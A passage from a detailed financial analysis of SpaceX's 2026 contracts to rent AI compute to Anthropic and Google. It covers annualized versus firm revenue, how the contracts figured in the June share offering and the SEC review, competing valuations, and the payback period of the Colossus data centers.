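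There is little sign that this happened. Google publicly attributed the contract to customer demand, which is plausible because Anthropic was also short of capacity then. Alphabet also could not quickly turn a higher share price into cash. Tolomia reports short-term restrictions on selling $80 billion of Alphabet's holding, and restrictions through the third quarter of 2027 on the other $14.1 billion. Alphabet owned 4.2% of SpaceX, so its share of SpaceX's profits would return only about four cents of every dollar that Google overpaid.

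The price is the best evidence that Google wasn't doing SpaceX a large favor. Even if Google's chips were no better than Anthropic's GB200s, the split of Anthropic's fee implies that Google overpaid by at most about $130 million a month, and the GB300's advantages could account for some or all of that. Google could still have rented more capacity than it needed, or signed in June rather than July to help SpaceX.

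## What the figure of $26 billion a year measures

Once Google's contract was known, reporters could add its $0.92 billion a month to Anthropic's $1.25 billion. The total is $2.17 billion a month, or $26.04 billion over twelve months. SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.67 billion, so the two rental contracts seemed to be worth 39% more per year than everything the company sold in 2025.

The figure of $26 billion a year is a correctly calculated run rate. Neither customer was paying its full fee on June 5, the day Google signed, and October 2026 would be the first month in which both paid in full.

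Reports differed in how clearly they explained the figure. Babu wrote for Reuters that the deals were worth roughly $26 billion "on an annual basis" and that Google's monthly payments would start in October. Tom's Hardware called the sum "projected annual data center revenue" in its headline, but the article said the two deals were "already worth more" than all of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic and Google Are Paying SpaceX $2.17 Billion Every Month* (2026) used the present tense in its headline four months too early, although the article gave the October start date for Google's payments. Fortune (2026) gave the most careful short version in July, writing that the contracts "could generate" about $26 billion annually.

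### The revenue mix it implied

The comparison with 2025 suggested that SpaceX was becoming a different kind of business. The table adds a full year of revenue from both contracts to unchanged 2025 revenue.

| Source of revenue | 2025 ($ billion) | Share | With both contracts ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 4.09 | 22% | 4.09 | 9% |
| Connectivity (Starlink) | 11.39 | 61% | 11.39 | 25% |
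| AI, excluding the two contracts | 3.20 | 17% | 3.20 | 7% |
| Anthropic | – | – | 15.00 | 34% |
| Google | – | – | 11.04 | 25% |
| Total | 18.67 | 100% | 44.71 | 100% |

By these figures, the two contracts account for 58% of SpaceX's revenue. Anthropic pays SpaceX more than all Starlink customers combined, and Google pays nearly as much as those customers do.

This mix assumes that both customers pay the full fee for twelve months, that neither cancels, and that nothing else at SpaceX grows. The last assumption was already wrong by the summer. SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, excluding the new rental income, was about $6.2 billion, or $24.9 billion at an annual rate, mainly because Starlink was growing quickly. That larger base lowers the contracts' share from 58% to 51%.

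A cancellation would change the revenue mix much more. If only Google left, rental income would be 38% of the total on the same base. If both left, SpaceX would again depend mostly on Starlink.

### What the contracts would bring in each year

Only two calendar years could include the full $26 billion. The next table shows the number of months at the full rate under the June terms if both contracts run to their stated end dates.

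| Calendar year | Anthropic ($ billion) | Google ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7.50 (6 months) | 2.76 (3 months) | 10.26, plus reduced fees |
| 2027 | 15.00 | 11.04 | 26.04 |
| 2028 | 15.00 | 11.04 | 26.04 |
| 2029 | 6.25 (5 months) | 5.52 (6 months) | 11.77 |
| Total | 43.75 | 30.36 | 74.11 |

A total for 2026 must also include the reduced fees from the ramp periods, which SpaceX did not disclose. Its second-quarter results help in estimating Anthropic's reduced fees. SpaceX attributed $1.6 billion of that quarter's revenue to its new rental contracts, and most of this must be Anthropic's fee for May and June, because Google signed only on June 5. The $1.6 billion is 64% of what Anthropic would have paid for two months at the full rate.

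Google's fee for July through September is still unknown, but it could not have been more than the full rate, or $2.76 billion for the three months. Under the June terms, SpaceX would therefore have earned between $11.9 billion and $14.6 billion in 2026. If Google paid half the full rate for those months, the total would be about $13.2 billion, which is about half the advertised annual figure but still about 70% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

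Even this estimate is based on Anthropic staying until the end of the year. If it had left at the first opportunity, in early November, SpaceX would have lost another $2.5 billion in 2026.

### Four amounts that are easy to confuse

Coverage of the contracts used at least four different measures, often in neighboring sentences.

| Measure | What it counts | Amount under the June terms |
|---|---|---|
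| Annualized revenue | One month of both full fees, times twelve | $26 billion |
| Recognized revenue | Service that SpaceX has already delivered | About $1.6 billion by June 30, 2026 |
| Headline contract value | Every monthly fee until mid-2029, if nobody cancels | About $75 billion |
| Firm revenue | Fees due before either customer could leave | About $12 billion to $15 billion |

Babu put the headline value of the two contracts at "more than $70 billion" if neither ends early. Others put it at $75 billion. The full-rate months alone add up to $74.1 billion, so the difference comes mostly from rounding and from how the reduced fees are counted.

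Mixing up these measures can lead to large errors. For example, the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors compared the $75 billion with a forecast by Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University. Damodaran had assumed that SpaceX's AI business would reach $160 billion in revenue in its tenth year. The newsletter wrote that, taken at face value, the contracts came "close to half" of that target. But the $75 billion covers three years, and the annual fee of $26 billion is only 16% of the one-year target. The newsletter argued that the contracts were weak support for the forecast, and the annual comparison would have strengthened its case.

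On SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company, Musk stressed that a projection of $1 trillion by 2030 meant revenue, not annualized revenue, according to Fortune (2026). On the same call, the chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said the company could reach its target of $100 billion in annualized revenue in December. SpaceX could meet that target with $8.3 billion of revenue in that month, and its revenue for all of 2026 would still be far below $100 billion.

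### How much the customers had to pay

Firm revenue is the hardest of the four to calculate because it depends on the notice clauses and on fees that SpaceX kept private.

The June terms committed Google to six months at the full rate, or $5.5 billion, as long as SpaceX delivered the chips on time. They committed Anthropic to four months at the full rate, or $5 billion.

Together these come to $10.5 billion. In June, a reader of the filings could only have guessed at the reduced fees, which might have been anywhere from close to nothing to just short of the full rate. Fees near the full rate would have added about $6 billion and brought the total to $16.6 billion. The $1.6 billion that SpaceX reported for the second quarter narrows the range for the total to between $12.1 billion and $14.9 billion.

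In early June, Cape Fear Advisors calculated a lower figure, estimating that the contracts could oblige the two customers to pay about $9 billion at most, and probably less. Its figure for Google was the same $5.5 billion. For Anthropic it counted only three months, or $3.8 billion, because it used the notice terms in the original prospectus rather than those in the June 1 amendment. With the three months added by the amendment, most of the firm period was at the full rate, which also weakens the newsletter's other objection that the period consisted of ramp months at an undisclosed price.

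### What the $14.1 billion includes

SpaceX (2026) published its own figure on August 4, reporting in its second-quarter results that it had entered into "several Cloud Services Agreements totaling $14.1 billion in contracted sales". A note at the end of the release defines contracted sales as the value of the contracts over the period in which neither SpaceX nor the customer can cancel them. This includes revenue that SpaceX had already recognized during the quarter and any payments it had received in advance.

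The $14.1 billion is firm revenue, counted from the day each contract began. It includes the $1.6 billion from the second quarter, so about $12.5 billion was still to come after June 30.

Some coverage made this hard to see. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026) gave both figures correctly but did not explain what "contracted sales" meant. Fortune wrote that $14.1 billion in new agreements had "fueled" the growth in AI revenue, which could suggest that this was the contracts' full value. Readers who remembered the $75 billion from June might have concluded that most of the business had disappeared. The Primer Desk (2026), a research site that examined the quarterly filings in detail, correctly explained that the two numbers describe the same contracts, with and without the months that either side could cancel.

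Readers can also use the figure to test the competing accounts of when Anthropic could leave. Each row below adds the $1.6 billion from the second quarter, Google's $5.5 billion and Anthropic's full-rate payments for the months it could not avoid. The low end of each range assumes Google paid nothing from July through September, and the high end assumes it paid the full rate.

| Account of Anthropic's terms | Earliest exit | Firm months at full rate | Firm revenue, both customers ($ billion) |
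|---|---|---|---|
| Original prospectus: 90 days' notice at any time | Early August 2026 | 1 | 8.4–11.1 |
| Amended prospectus: three months, then 90 days' notice | Early November 2026 | 4 | 12.1–14.9 |
| Longer reading of Musk's post: 180 days, then 90 days' notice | End of January 2027 | 7 | 15.9–18.6 |
| The Next Web (2026): notice only after December 31, as for Google | End of March 2027 | 9 | 18.4–21.1 |

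Only the amended prospectus fits, because it leaves about $2 billion for Google's summer fee. That is 72% of the full rate, which is plausible given that Anthropic paid about 64% during its own ramp-up period.

The match is good but not conclusive. "Several" agreements could include smaller customers that SpaceX did not name, in which case Google's summer fee was lower than $2 billion. The word could also refer to just these two customers, since the prospectus describes Anthropic's part as more than one agreement. SpaceX may also have left Google out because the contract depended on delivery. If so, the remaining $12.5 billion would have to be ten months of Anthropic's fee, and no published version of the terms commits Anthropic for that long.

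SpaceX reported a backlog of $47.5 billion at the same time. The backlog covers signed business across all three segments, including launches and government satellite contracts, so it is not a measure of the rental contracts. The Primer Desk reports that SpaceX expected to turn 56% of it, or about $26.6 billion, into revenue within a year. That amount is close to the annualized fees only by coincidence.

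The firm amount also changes over time. It was high in the summer of 2026 because both contracts had opening periods in which nobody could give notice. Under the June terms, those periods would end by January 2027, and from then on each customer would owe only the next 90 days. At the full rate, that is about $6.5 billion for both, less than half of the $14.1 billion. The amount would stay at that level until someone gave notice, because the 90 days would always be counted from the current date.

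### Would the customers have stayed?

A sceptic can fairly conclude that SpaceX had secured less than a fifth of the $75 billion. The Primer Desk adds the more serious point that SpaceX's own commitments were much harder to cancel. At the end of June it had about $28 billion of obligations it could not cancel, mainly for AI equipment and computing capacity from other companies, and $22 billion of that was due in 2027. The secured rental income would cover about half of the $28 billion, and most of it would arrive before 2027.

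But the firm amount is a minimum. It would be a good forecast only if both customers were likely to leave as soon as they could, and in June there was little reason to expect that, because both were short of capacity. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate in May that Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion in annualized revenue while Grok made less than $1 billion. If Anthropic had given up the chips, it would have had to turn away customers again unless it could serve them elsewhere.

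SpaceX could also have rented the chips to someone else. The buildings, power supply and network were already there, and Anthropic had expected to take over all of Colossus 1 within a month of announcing its deal. A departing customer would keep paying through the notice period while SpaceX looked for a replacement. If Anthropic had given notice and a new customer had started paying five months later, SpaceX would have lost two months of fees, or $2.5 billion. That is far less than the about $36 billion in fees that would remain on the contract if Anthropic left at the start of 2027.

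The price a replacement customer would pay is harder to predict. At the typical rents Mirae Asset used in the spring, a new customer would have paid only about half to three-fifths as much as Anthropic. But Google agreed in June to pay close to the public list rate, and in late November Musk said SpaceX's average rental price had gone up. While the shortage lasted, SpaceX might have rented the same chips for more.

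Anthropic and Google would be most likely to leave when computing capacity became plentiful and cheap, which is also when SpaceX would find it hardest to replace them. Because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, it could also ask for a lower price, and SpaceX would have to weigh the discount against the risk of idle data centers. If both had negotiated a 20% reduction, the $26 billion a year would have fallen to $20.8 billion.

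A severe shortage could reduce the rental income as well, because SpaceX might want the chips for itself. Its prospectus describes the rented chips as "excess capacity" that the company could move back to its own projects, and Musk said in May that it might need to. SpaceX would then give up a known monthly fee in the hope of earning more from Grok, whose subscriptions had so far brought in very little by comparison.

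## How the rental contracts figured in the June share offering

SpaceX was preparing to sell shares before it had rented any chips to Anthropic or Google. It sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus on March 30, 2026, according to Usvyatsky and McKenna's *Post-mortem* (2026), an account of the SEC's review. Two days later, Fortune's *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO* (2026) reported that the company might seek a valuation above $1.75 trillion. Both contracts became public in roughly the last five weeks before trading began.

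| Date in 2026 | Share offering | Rental contracts |
|---|---|---|
| March 30 | SpaceX sends the SEC a confidential draft | |
| April 24 | SEC staff send their first comments | |
| May 6 | | SpaceX and Anthropic announce their deal, without a price |
| May 20 | SpaceX publishes its prospectus | The prospectus includes Anthropic's monthly fee |
| May 28 | | Musk describes a 180-day lease |
| May 29 | SEC staff ask about the Anthropic contract | |
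| June 1 | SpaceX replies and amends the prospectus | The amendment adds a three-month minimum |
| June 3 | The roadshow begins | |
| June 5 | | SpaceX signs the Google contract and publishes its terms |
| June 11 | The SEC clears the offering | |
| June 12 | Trading begins on Nasdaq | |

SpaceX offered 555,555,555 shares at $135 each to raise $75 billion. With about 13.1 billion shares in existence after the sale, that price valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. The banks that ran the sale used their option to buy another 83.3 million shares, which brought the proceeds to about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The previous record for an initial public offering was Saudi Aramco's $29 billion in 2019. On June 12 the shares closed at $161, 19% above the offer price.

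SpaceX named a single price near the start of its offering, whereas most companies publish a price range, hear from investors during the roadshow (a series of presentations to them) and then choose a final price. SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), a supplement dated June 4, already gave the price as fixed at $135. SpaceX signed the Google contract the next day. Its bankers may well have known that a second contract was close, but public news of another $11 billion a year in fees did not change the offering price.

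SpaceX used the Anthropic contract to sell the shares. Cape Fear Advisors found the contract's monthly fee in the June 4 roadshow material and in the documents for small investors in Britain.

### The AI business in the prospectus

SpaceX told investors that its total addressable market, meaning all the revenue available to every seller of the products it makes or plans to make, was $28.5 trillion. It called this the largest "in human history", as The Information noted. About $26.5 trillion of it, or 93%, was AI. Connectivity accounted for $1.6 trillion and space for less than $0.4 trillion. (Some accounts of the filing put the AI part at $25.6 trillion, but the larger figure is the one that adds up with the other two.)

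AI supplied 17% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 and none of its profit. PitchBook's *SpaceX IPO live updates* (2026) noted the mismatch between these figures and the company's "AI-first" positioning. Finance professor Damodaran thought it "beyond plausible" that xAI could win a significant share of the AI market.

SpaceX's most distinctive plan was to put data centers in orbit. In the prospectus, SpaceX argued that its reusable rockets and its experience mass-producing satellites could allow "cost-effective and rapid deployment" of satellites that carry AI chips. In *SpaceX Initiation Report*, a March study for PitchBook, Granda (2026) calculated that the full target of up to a million satellites would take about 6,667 Starship flights a year. Those flights would carry roughly 530 times the mass that the whole world now launches. He included no revenue from the plan in his forecasts.

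Compute rental stood between Starlink, which was earning money in 2026, and the orbital data centers, which might earn money many years later. After the Anthropic deal, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX now offered AI computing as a large-scale service and expected to expand it, particularly through orbital data centers, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*. On this view, Anthropic and Google were the first customers for a computing service that SpaceX would later supply from space.

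The contracts support part of that argument because they show that large buyers will rent compute from SpaceX at a high price, though few people doubted the demand for compute in 2026. The doubt was about whether SpaceX could supply it from orbit at a competitive cost, and the contracts provide no evidence on this because they cover data centers in Memphis.

SpaceX gave rental a more modest role in the prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors quotes its description of a "dual monetization strategy", in which SpaceX would run its own models in its data centers and sell "excess capacity" to "a limited number of third parties". The last phrase was also fair warning that rental revenue would depend on few customers, since SpaceX went on to name only two large tenants. SpaceX also disclosed that the Anthropic agreements "may be terminated by either party", in a passage that Willison reproduced.

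SpaceX also warned in its risk factors that it needed significantly more AI chips than it could currently get. This appears to conflict with the phrase "excess capacity" and with SpaceX's statement that it had enough compute for its own models. The statements are compatible if the surplus was temporary and the shortage concerned SpaceX's later plans. But in that case, investors could not count on SpaceX renting out the same chips until 2029.

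### The SEC's question

SEC staff review a prospectus before the company can sell shares, and send written comments that the company must answer. Their first letter to SpaceX contained 56 comments. Usvyatsky and McKenna compare this with a recent Deloitte sample of 50 offerings, in which the average was 22 and the highest was 45. But complicated companies do get long letters. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase received 55 comments in 2020, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba received 86 in 2014. SpaceX's review took four rounds, which is normal.

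The question about Anthropic came in the letter of May 29. Cape Fear Advisors reproduces it in full. The staff noted that SpaceX had made revisions "in response to prior comment 3", including the statement that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month. They then wrote, "Please tell us what consideration you gave to filing this agreement."

The first part of that comment suggests that SpaceX published the price on May 20 at least partly because the SEC staff had asked for more information, though it is unclear from the wording exactly what the staff had requested in the earlier comment.

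"Filing" the agreement would have meant attaching the contract itself to the prospectus, where anyone could read it, perhaps with some sensitive details blacked out. The staff cited Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rule on this. In outline, it works as follows:

1. A company must file a contract that is material (important to investors) and that falls outside the ordinary course of its business.
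2. It generally does not have to file a contract of the kind that ordinarily accompanies its business.
3. It must file even an ordinary contract if it belongs to one of four categories. One of these is a contract on which the business is "substantially dependent".

SpaceX's lawyers replied on June 1. According to Cape Fear Advisors, they wrote that SpaceX had made the Anthropic agreements in the ordinary course of business and that the agreements fit none of the four categories. They gave two reasons why SpaceX was not substantially dependent on the agreements. First, if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. Second, either company could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences", which SpaceX called "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement".

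The first reason is fairly strong. Four days after the reply, Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs at about the public list price, so another large buyer clearly existed. Replacing a tenant of 325,000 GPUs would still have been much harder than "easily" implies, especially at Anthropic's price.

The second is weaker. A notice clause limits what the customer has promised to pay, but a supplier can depend heavily on a customer who is free to leave, and that dependence is more dangerous. SpaceX's conclusion was still defensible on the figures at the time. The rule's example of dependence is a continuing contract to sell the major part of a company's products. Anthropic had been paying for about a month, at a reduced fee. Even a full year of its fees, added to SpaceX's 2025 revenue, would have been about 45% of the total.

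The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors objects that SpaceX could not treat the contract as both important enough to sell an offering and ordinary enough to change without notice. This is a little too strict, because the rule allows a contract to matter greatly to investors even if the company does not depend on it. But the newsletter is right that the exit clause, which was the main weakness of the $45 billion contract for investors, was also the reason SpaceX gave the SEC for keeping the text private.

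Musk's posts added to the confusion. His description of a 180-day lease appeared the day before the staff's question. Companies usually say little outside the prospectus in the weeks before an offering, but The Information reported that SpaceX did not follow this convention.

SpaceX never filed the agreements, and the SEC cleared the offering on June 11. The letters became public only on July 13, so people who bought shares in June could not read SpaceX's argument that it did not depend on Anthropic. They also had to rely on SpaceX's summary of the contract. The full text would have settled whether the minimum period was three months or 180 days, and it might have shown what Anthropic paid during the ramp period.

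### The arguments over the contracts

The simplest argument for the contracts was that they turned idle chips into income. The AI segment had an operating loss of $2.469 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* presented the Anthropic fee as at least part of SpaceX's answer to that loss. If the segment's other revenue and costs had stayed the same, the full fee of $3.75 billion a quarter would have turned the loss into a profit of about $1.3 billion. But the two customers' combined fees of $6.5 billion a quarter would not have covered new construction, because the segment was investing $7.7 billion a quarter.

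Sceptics argued that the income might not last. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors made the most detailed case, which got stronger on July 22, when Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD announced up to 2 gigawatts of new capacity, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027. The newsletter reasoned that Anthropic would first use capacity it owned or had already paid for, and would give up a rental costing $1.25 billion a month before anything else. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* similarly described the Colossus site as a temporary solution for Anthropic.

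SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers for its data centers, but this is true only while chips are scarce.

In *SpaceX Update*, published five days after the listing, PitchBook's analyst Granda (2026) called the extra value that investors placed on AI "real but fragile". He thought each party had a reason to cancel. Google might leave once its own data centers were ready, Anthropic might not want to fund a competitor if Grok improved, and SpaceX might want the chips back for Grok. The last two become more likely if Grok does well. Investors therefore could not safely add the full value of large rental income to that of a successful Grok, because both would depend on the same chips.

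Who the customers were mattered as well as how much they paid. Morningstar argued that the Anthropic deal proved SpaceX's data centers were a valuable business regardless of how the company's own AI models fared. PitchBook likewise said the deal validated SpaceX's infrastructure strategy.

The short-seller Jim Chanos saw the same facts as a retreat. He thought xAI was turning from a developer of leading AI models into a "neocloud", a company that rents out GPUs. He called that "a commodity business", which the stock market values far less highly. Granda's figures support Chanos on the valuation. The median AI infrastructure company in Granda's comparison was worth 11.4 times its expected 2026 revenue, while SpaceX as a whole listed at 47.8 times.

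The answer to Chanos is that a commodity can be very profitable when it is scarce. Granda considered owning capacity during a shortage the only lasting advantage in AI infrastructure at the time. He therefore described buyers as betting that the shortage would continue and the contracts would hold, not that xAI would build the best model.

Hardly anyone outside the company seems to have argued that the contracts were good for Grok. Even Morningstar, which admired the deal, reasoned that if Grok were SpaceX's real advantage, a direct competitor would be the least likely company to rent these servers. Granda thought xAI was losing, and that SpaceX had effectively conceded this by agreeing to spend $60 billion on Cursor. SpaceX said it had kept enough capacity for its own models, but Granda estimated that the two contracts took up about 73% of the combined capacity then at both sites.

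He also calculated that SpaceX could earn nearly $60 billion a year in rent if it leased out its entire planned 1.5 gigawatts. At the average price of the first two contracts, the figure is closer to $53 billion. Leasing out all of that capacity would leave Grok with no chips at these sites, so it would be hard for SpaceX to maximize its rental profit and still be an "AI-first" company.

### Valuations before and after

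Granda published his $1.4 trillion estimate, which excluded xAI, in March, two months before the Anthropic deal. The next day, Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX $1.75 Trillion Valuation Is ‘Justifiable,’ PitchBook Says* (2026) reported that he could justify an even higher price for investors willing to wait three to five years. According to FinTech Weekly (2026), Bloomberg reported on April 2 that SpaceX had raised its target valuation above $2 trillion in early talks with investors.

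Damodaran valued SpaceX at $1.25 trillion to $1.35 trillion on June 4, after the prospectus but before the Google contract. He had doubled his long-term revenue target for AI from $80 billion to $160 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors, he cited SpaceX's ambitions, the Cursor deal and "the indications in the prospectus" as reasons, but not the Anthropic rental. His target was for AI products and services sold to businesses at a 25% operating margin, which is a different kind of income from data-center rent.

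Morningstar analysts Nicolas Owens and Suryansh Sharma gave the lowest prominent estimate of SpaceX's fair value, $780 billion. Their most optimistic case was $1.97 trillion, which required fully reusable Starships and commercially viable data centers in orbit. They gave that case a 7% chance.

| Date in 2026 | Valuation or target | Amount ($ trillion) | Covers xAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | Price in the xAI merger | 1.25 | Yes, at about 0.25 |
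| March 2 | Granda | 1.4 | No |
| April 1 | Target reported by Fortune | Above 1.75 | Yes |
| April 2 | Target reported by Bloomberg | Above 2 | Yes |
| June 4 | Damodaran | 1.25–1.35 | Yes |
| Shortly before listing | Owens and Sharma | 0.78 | Yes |
| June 11 | Offering price | 1.77 | Yes |
| June 12 | First day's close | 2.1 | Yes |
| June 17 | Granda | 2.6–2.7 | Yes |

Granda's June estimate of SpaceX's value was nearly double his March estimate, almost entirely because he added the AI business, which he had left out in March. He valued the rocket and Starlink businesses at about $1.5 trillion in June, only slightly more than in March. The two estimates are not comparable, so the difference between them doesn't show how much value the contracts added.

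How much of that AI value came from the contracts depends on the valuation method. Granda values each of SpaceX's businesses by comparing it with listed companies in the same industry. He expected $16.3 billion of AI infrastructure revenue in 2026, most of it presumably from Anthropic and Google. Multiplying this by the comparable companies' median price-to-sales ratio of 11.4 gives $187 billion, which is less than the $250 billion that SpaceX paid for xAI in February. Under his preferred method, which gives fast-growing companies a higher multiple, the same revenue is worth $1.18 trillion, or 73 times sales.

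If the February merger price is the baseline, the contracts added either nothing or more than $900 billion in value. That baseline is doubtful because Musk controlled both merging companies.

The higher number also relies on the generous assumption that revenue will keep growing. Revenue from a large new contract rises sharply in the first year because it starts from zero, but under the June terms both monthly fees would then stay the same until 2029. A growth multiple makes sense for this business only if SpaceX keeps signing new customers or raising its prices.

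The contracts also made the offering price look less extreme. At $135 a share, SpaceX was valued at about 95 times its 2025 revenue but only 48 times Granda's forecast for 2026. If SpaceX received about $13 billion from the two customers in 2026, excluding that money from his forecast would raise the second multiple to about 74.

### Why the effect on the price is unknown

Analysts normally measure how news affects a company's value by comparing its share price just before and just after the news comes out. They could not do this for the rental contracts because SpaceX had no public share price until June 12, when investors already knew about both. Even a share price from May would not have isolated the effect of Anthropic's fee, because investors learned the fee on the same day as SpaceX's losses, debts and Starship costs.

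The valuation targets also don't show whether the contracts affected the price. SpaceX was discussing a valuation of $1.75 trillion before it had either contract, and it sold its shares at a valuation of $1.77 trillion after it had both. The contracts may have made little difference, or they may have kept the price from falling when investors saw how much the AI segment was losing. Stocktwits called the Anthropic deal "critical" ahead of the offering, which fits the second explanation, but no one can observe what SpaceX would have been worth without it.

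The contracts were directly worth at most $5.70 per share, which is their full headline value of about $75 billion before any costs and assuming that neither customer ever cancels. The $14.1 billion that SpaceX later reported as firm comes to about $1.10 per share. Any larger effect on the $135 share price must have come from what investors thought the contracts implied about future customers and prices.

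The share price soon moved by far more than that. It closed the second day at $192.50, 43% above the offering price, which valued the company at about $2.5 trillion. By June 30 it had fallen to $170.86. In late July the shares traded at about half their first-week peak, and in early August they traded below the $135 offering price, so investors who had bought in the offering and kept their shares were losing money.

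There is little reason to blame the contracts for the fall. On July 22, Cape Fear Advisors found no filing showing that either customer had given notice or changed its terms. The AMD announcement that day made Anthropic's long-term need for Colossus less certain, but it concerned capacity that would arrive in 2027. Granda had warned in June that the shares could often swing by 20% to 30%, because SpaceX had sold only 4.2% of the company in the base offering and small investors had received about 30% of that. He also expected downward pressure on the price as existing shareholders gradually became free to sell. The drop from $192.50 to $135 took about $750 billion off SpaceX's market value, ten times what Anthropic and Google would pay in total if they stayed until 2029.

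## Building the capacity: cost, payback and delivery

In May 2026 Morningstar, using research by its subsidiary PitchBook, reported that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. In August SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said new capacity pays for itself in less than a year. Morningstar's estimate leaves out the chips, which are most of the cost. Johnsen's claim holds up well for the Google contract but is borderline for the Anthropic one.

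### The claim of payback in under a month

A payback period is the time it takes for an asset's income to equal what its owner spent on it. Morningstar's claim comes from a single line in the confidential March 30 draft of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX reported "construction costs" of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, which it then called Macrohard, compared with an industry benchmark of $12.3 million.

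Morningstar did not show its calculation, but it probably multiplied Colossus 1's power draw of about 300 megawatts by $2.7 million per megawatt. That gives $810 million, or about two-thirds of what Anthropic pays in a month.

According to the article, payback would take 2.2 months even if the cost were double. That figure cannot come from the same calculation, because doubling $810 million gives a payback of only 1.3 months. It is consistent with a capacity of 510 megawatts, which is Colossus 1 plus the 210-megawatt first cluster at Colossus 2, and which Anthropic appears to be renting. At the original cost per megawatt, payback for that capacity is 1.1 months, so "under a month" is slightly too short even without considering the chips.

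The $2.7 million in "construction costs" almost certainly covers the buildings with their power and cooling equipment, but not the computing hardware. At that rate, the two clusters would have cost $1.16 billion for about 220,000 GPUs, or $5,300 per GPU, which is about what CoreWeave charges for three weeks' use of one GB200. SpaceX's accounts also show that its servers and networking gear had cost $22.7 billion by the end of 2025.

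SpaceX dropped the number from the next draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated May 7, and wrote only that its costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks". It also removed a claim that it had built "eight-fold faster" than the benchmark. It made both changes two weeks after the SEC staff sent their first comments. Morningstar treated the deletion of the number as an important omission, but SpaceX may simply have cut comparisons that it would have had to defend.

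### Payback with the chips included

In October Cape Fear Advisors used SpaceX's own figures to estimate the full cost at $22.5 billion to $34.5 billion per gigawatt. The low end comes from the most favorable reading of SpaceX's spending forecast for the fourth quarter. The high end divides everything the AI segment had spent since 2023 by the capacity installed at the end of September, which overstates the cost because some of that money went into sites still under construction. robonomics uses an estimate of $29 billion from the investment firm ARK.

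As a check, the newsletter also gives costs for other companies, including about $30 billion per gigawatt for CoreWeave and $37 billion for Monarch, a site of the data-center company Nscale.

At Colossus 2, each newer GPU and its supporting equipment draws about 2 kilowatts, so Google's 110,000 GPUs need about 220 megawatts. The table applies each estimate to this capacity.

| Cost estimate | Per gigawatt ($ billion) | Per installed GPU | Google's 110,000 GPUs ($ billion) | Months of Google's full fee |
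|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction only (March draft) | 2.7 | $5,400 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cape Fear Advisors, low | 22.5 | $45,000 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| robonomics | 29 | $58,000 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Cape Fear Advisors, high | 34.5 | $69,000 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| Nscale's Monarch site | 37 | $74,000 | 8.1 | 8.8 |

Even the most expensive row supports Johnsen's statement on the August earnings call that "We're getting less than a one-year payback", as quoted by Bavto (2026). He added that capital was becoming "almost an item that you would put otherwise in COGS", or cost of goods sold, which is what a company spends to produce what it sells. His point was that a machine that earns back its price within a year is more like a running expense than a long-term investment.

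At 510 megawatts, the Anthropic contract has a payback period of 9 to 14 months under the same range of SpaceX costs. robonomics assumes that Anthropic's chips need about 590 megawatts and puts the rent at roughly $25 billion a year per gigawatt, which implies a payback period of about 14 months.

Payback matters less for the chips Anthropic rents, because xAI had already bought most of them for Grok. SpaceX probably had to install new chips for Google, so it could still have decided that the rent was too low to justify the cost.

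### Power, staff, interest and depreciation

These payback periods compare the purchase price with the whole rent and leave out the cost of running the machines. The next table estimates one full year of the Google contract, using the middle cost of $6.4 billion. SpaceX does not publish its costs by customer, so the assumptions are only illustrative.

| Item | Assumption | $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
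| Rent | Full fee for 12 months | 11.0 |
| Electricity | 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus 30% for cooling and losses | −0.2 |
| Staff, repairs and other running costs | 5% of the purchase price | −0.3 |
| Interest | 6% on the whole purchase price | −0.4 |
| Depreciation | Everything written off over five years | −1.3 |
| Left before tax | | 8.9 |

(Rounding accounts for small differences.)

Electricity costs less than 2% of the rent, even though AI data centers are notorious for how much they use. If the price of power tripled, SpaceX's costs would rise by only $0.4 billion a year.

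Including electricity, running costs and interest lengthens the payback period from seven months to about seven and a half. Depreciation does not lengthen it, because the calculation already includes the price of the chips, but it does reduce the profit SpaceX reports. If the chips were worthless after three years instead of five, SpaceX would still keep about $8 billion a year.

A lower rent would hurt SpaceX's returns far more. If Google paid half as much, payback would take about 17 months, and the yearly profit would fall from $8.9 billion to $3.3 billion. The contract would still make money, but Johnsen's claim of a one-year payback would no longer be true. That claim therefore depends mostly on the high price of compute in 2026, much less on how cheaply SpaceX builds.

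### If a tenant leaves early

Seven and a half months of full fees starting October 1 would run until mid-May 2027, but Google can leave at the start of April.

| What Google does | Rent ($ billion) | Running costs and interest ($ billion) | Left after the $6.4 billion purchase ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays until June 2029 | 30.4 | 2.5 | +21.5 |
| Leaves in April 2027; after three idle months a new tenant pays half the price until June 2029 | 16.6 | 2.5 | +7.7 |
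| Leaves in April 2027, and nobody rents the chips again | 5.5 | 0.5 | −1.3 |

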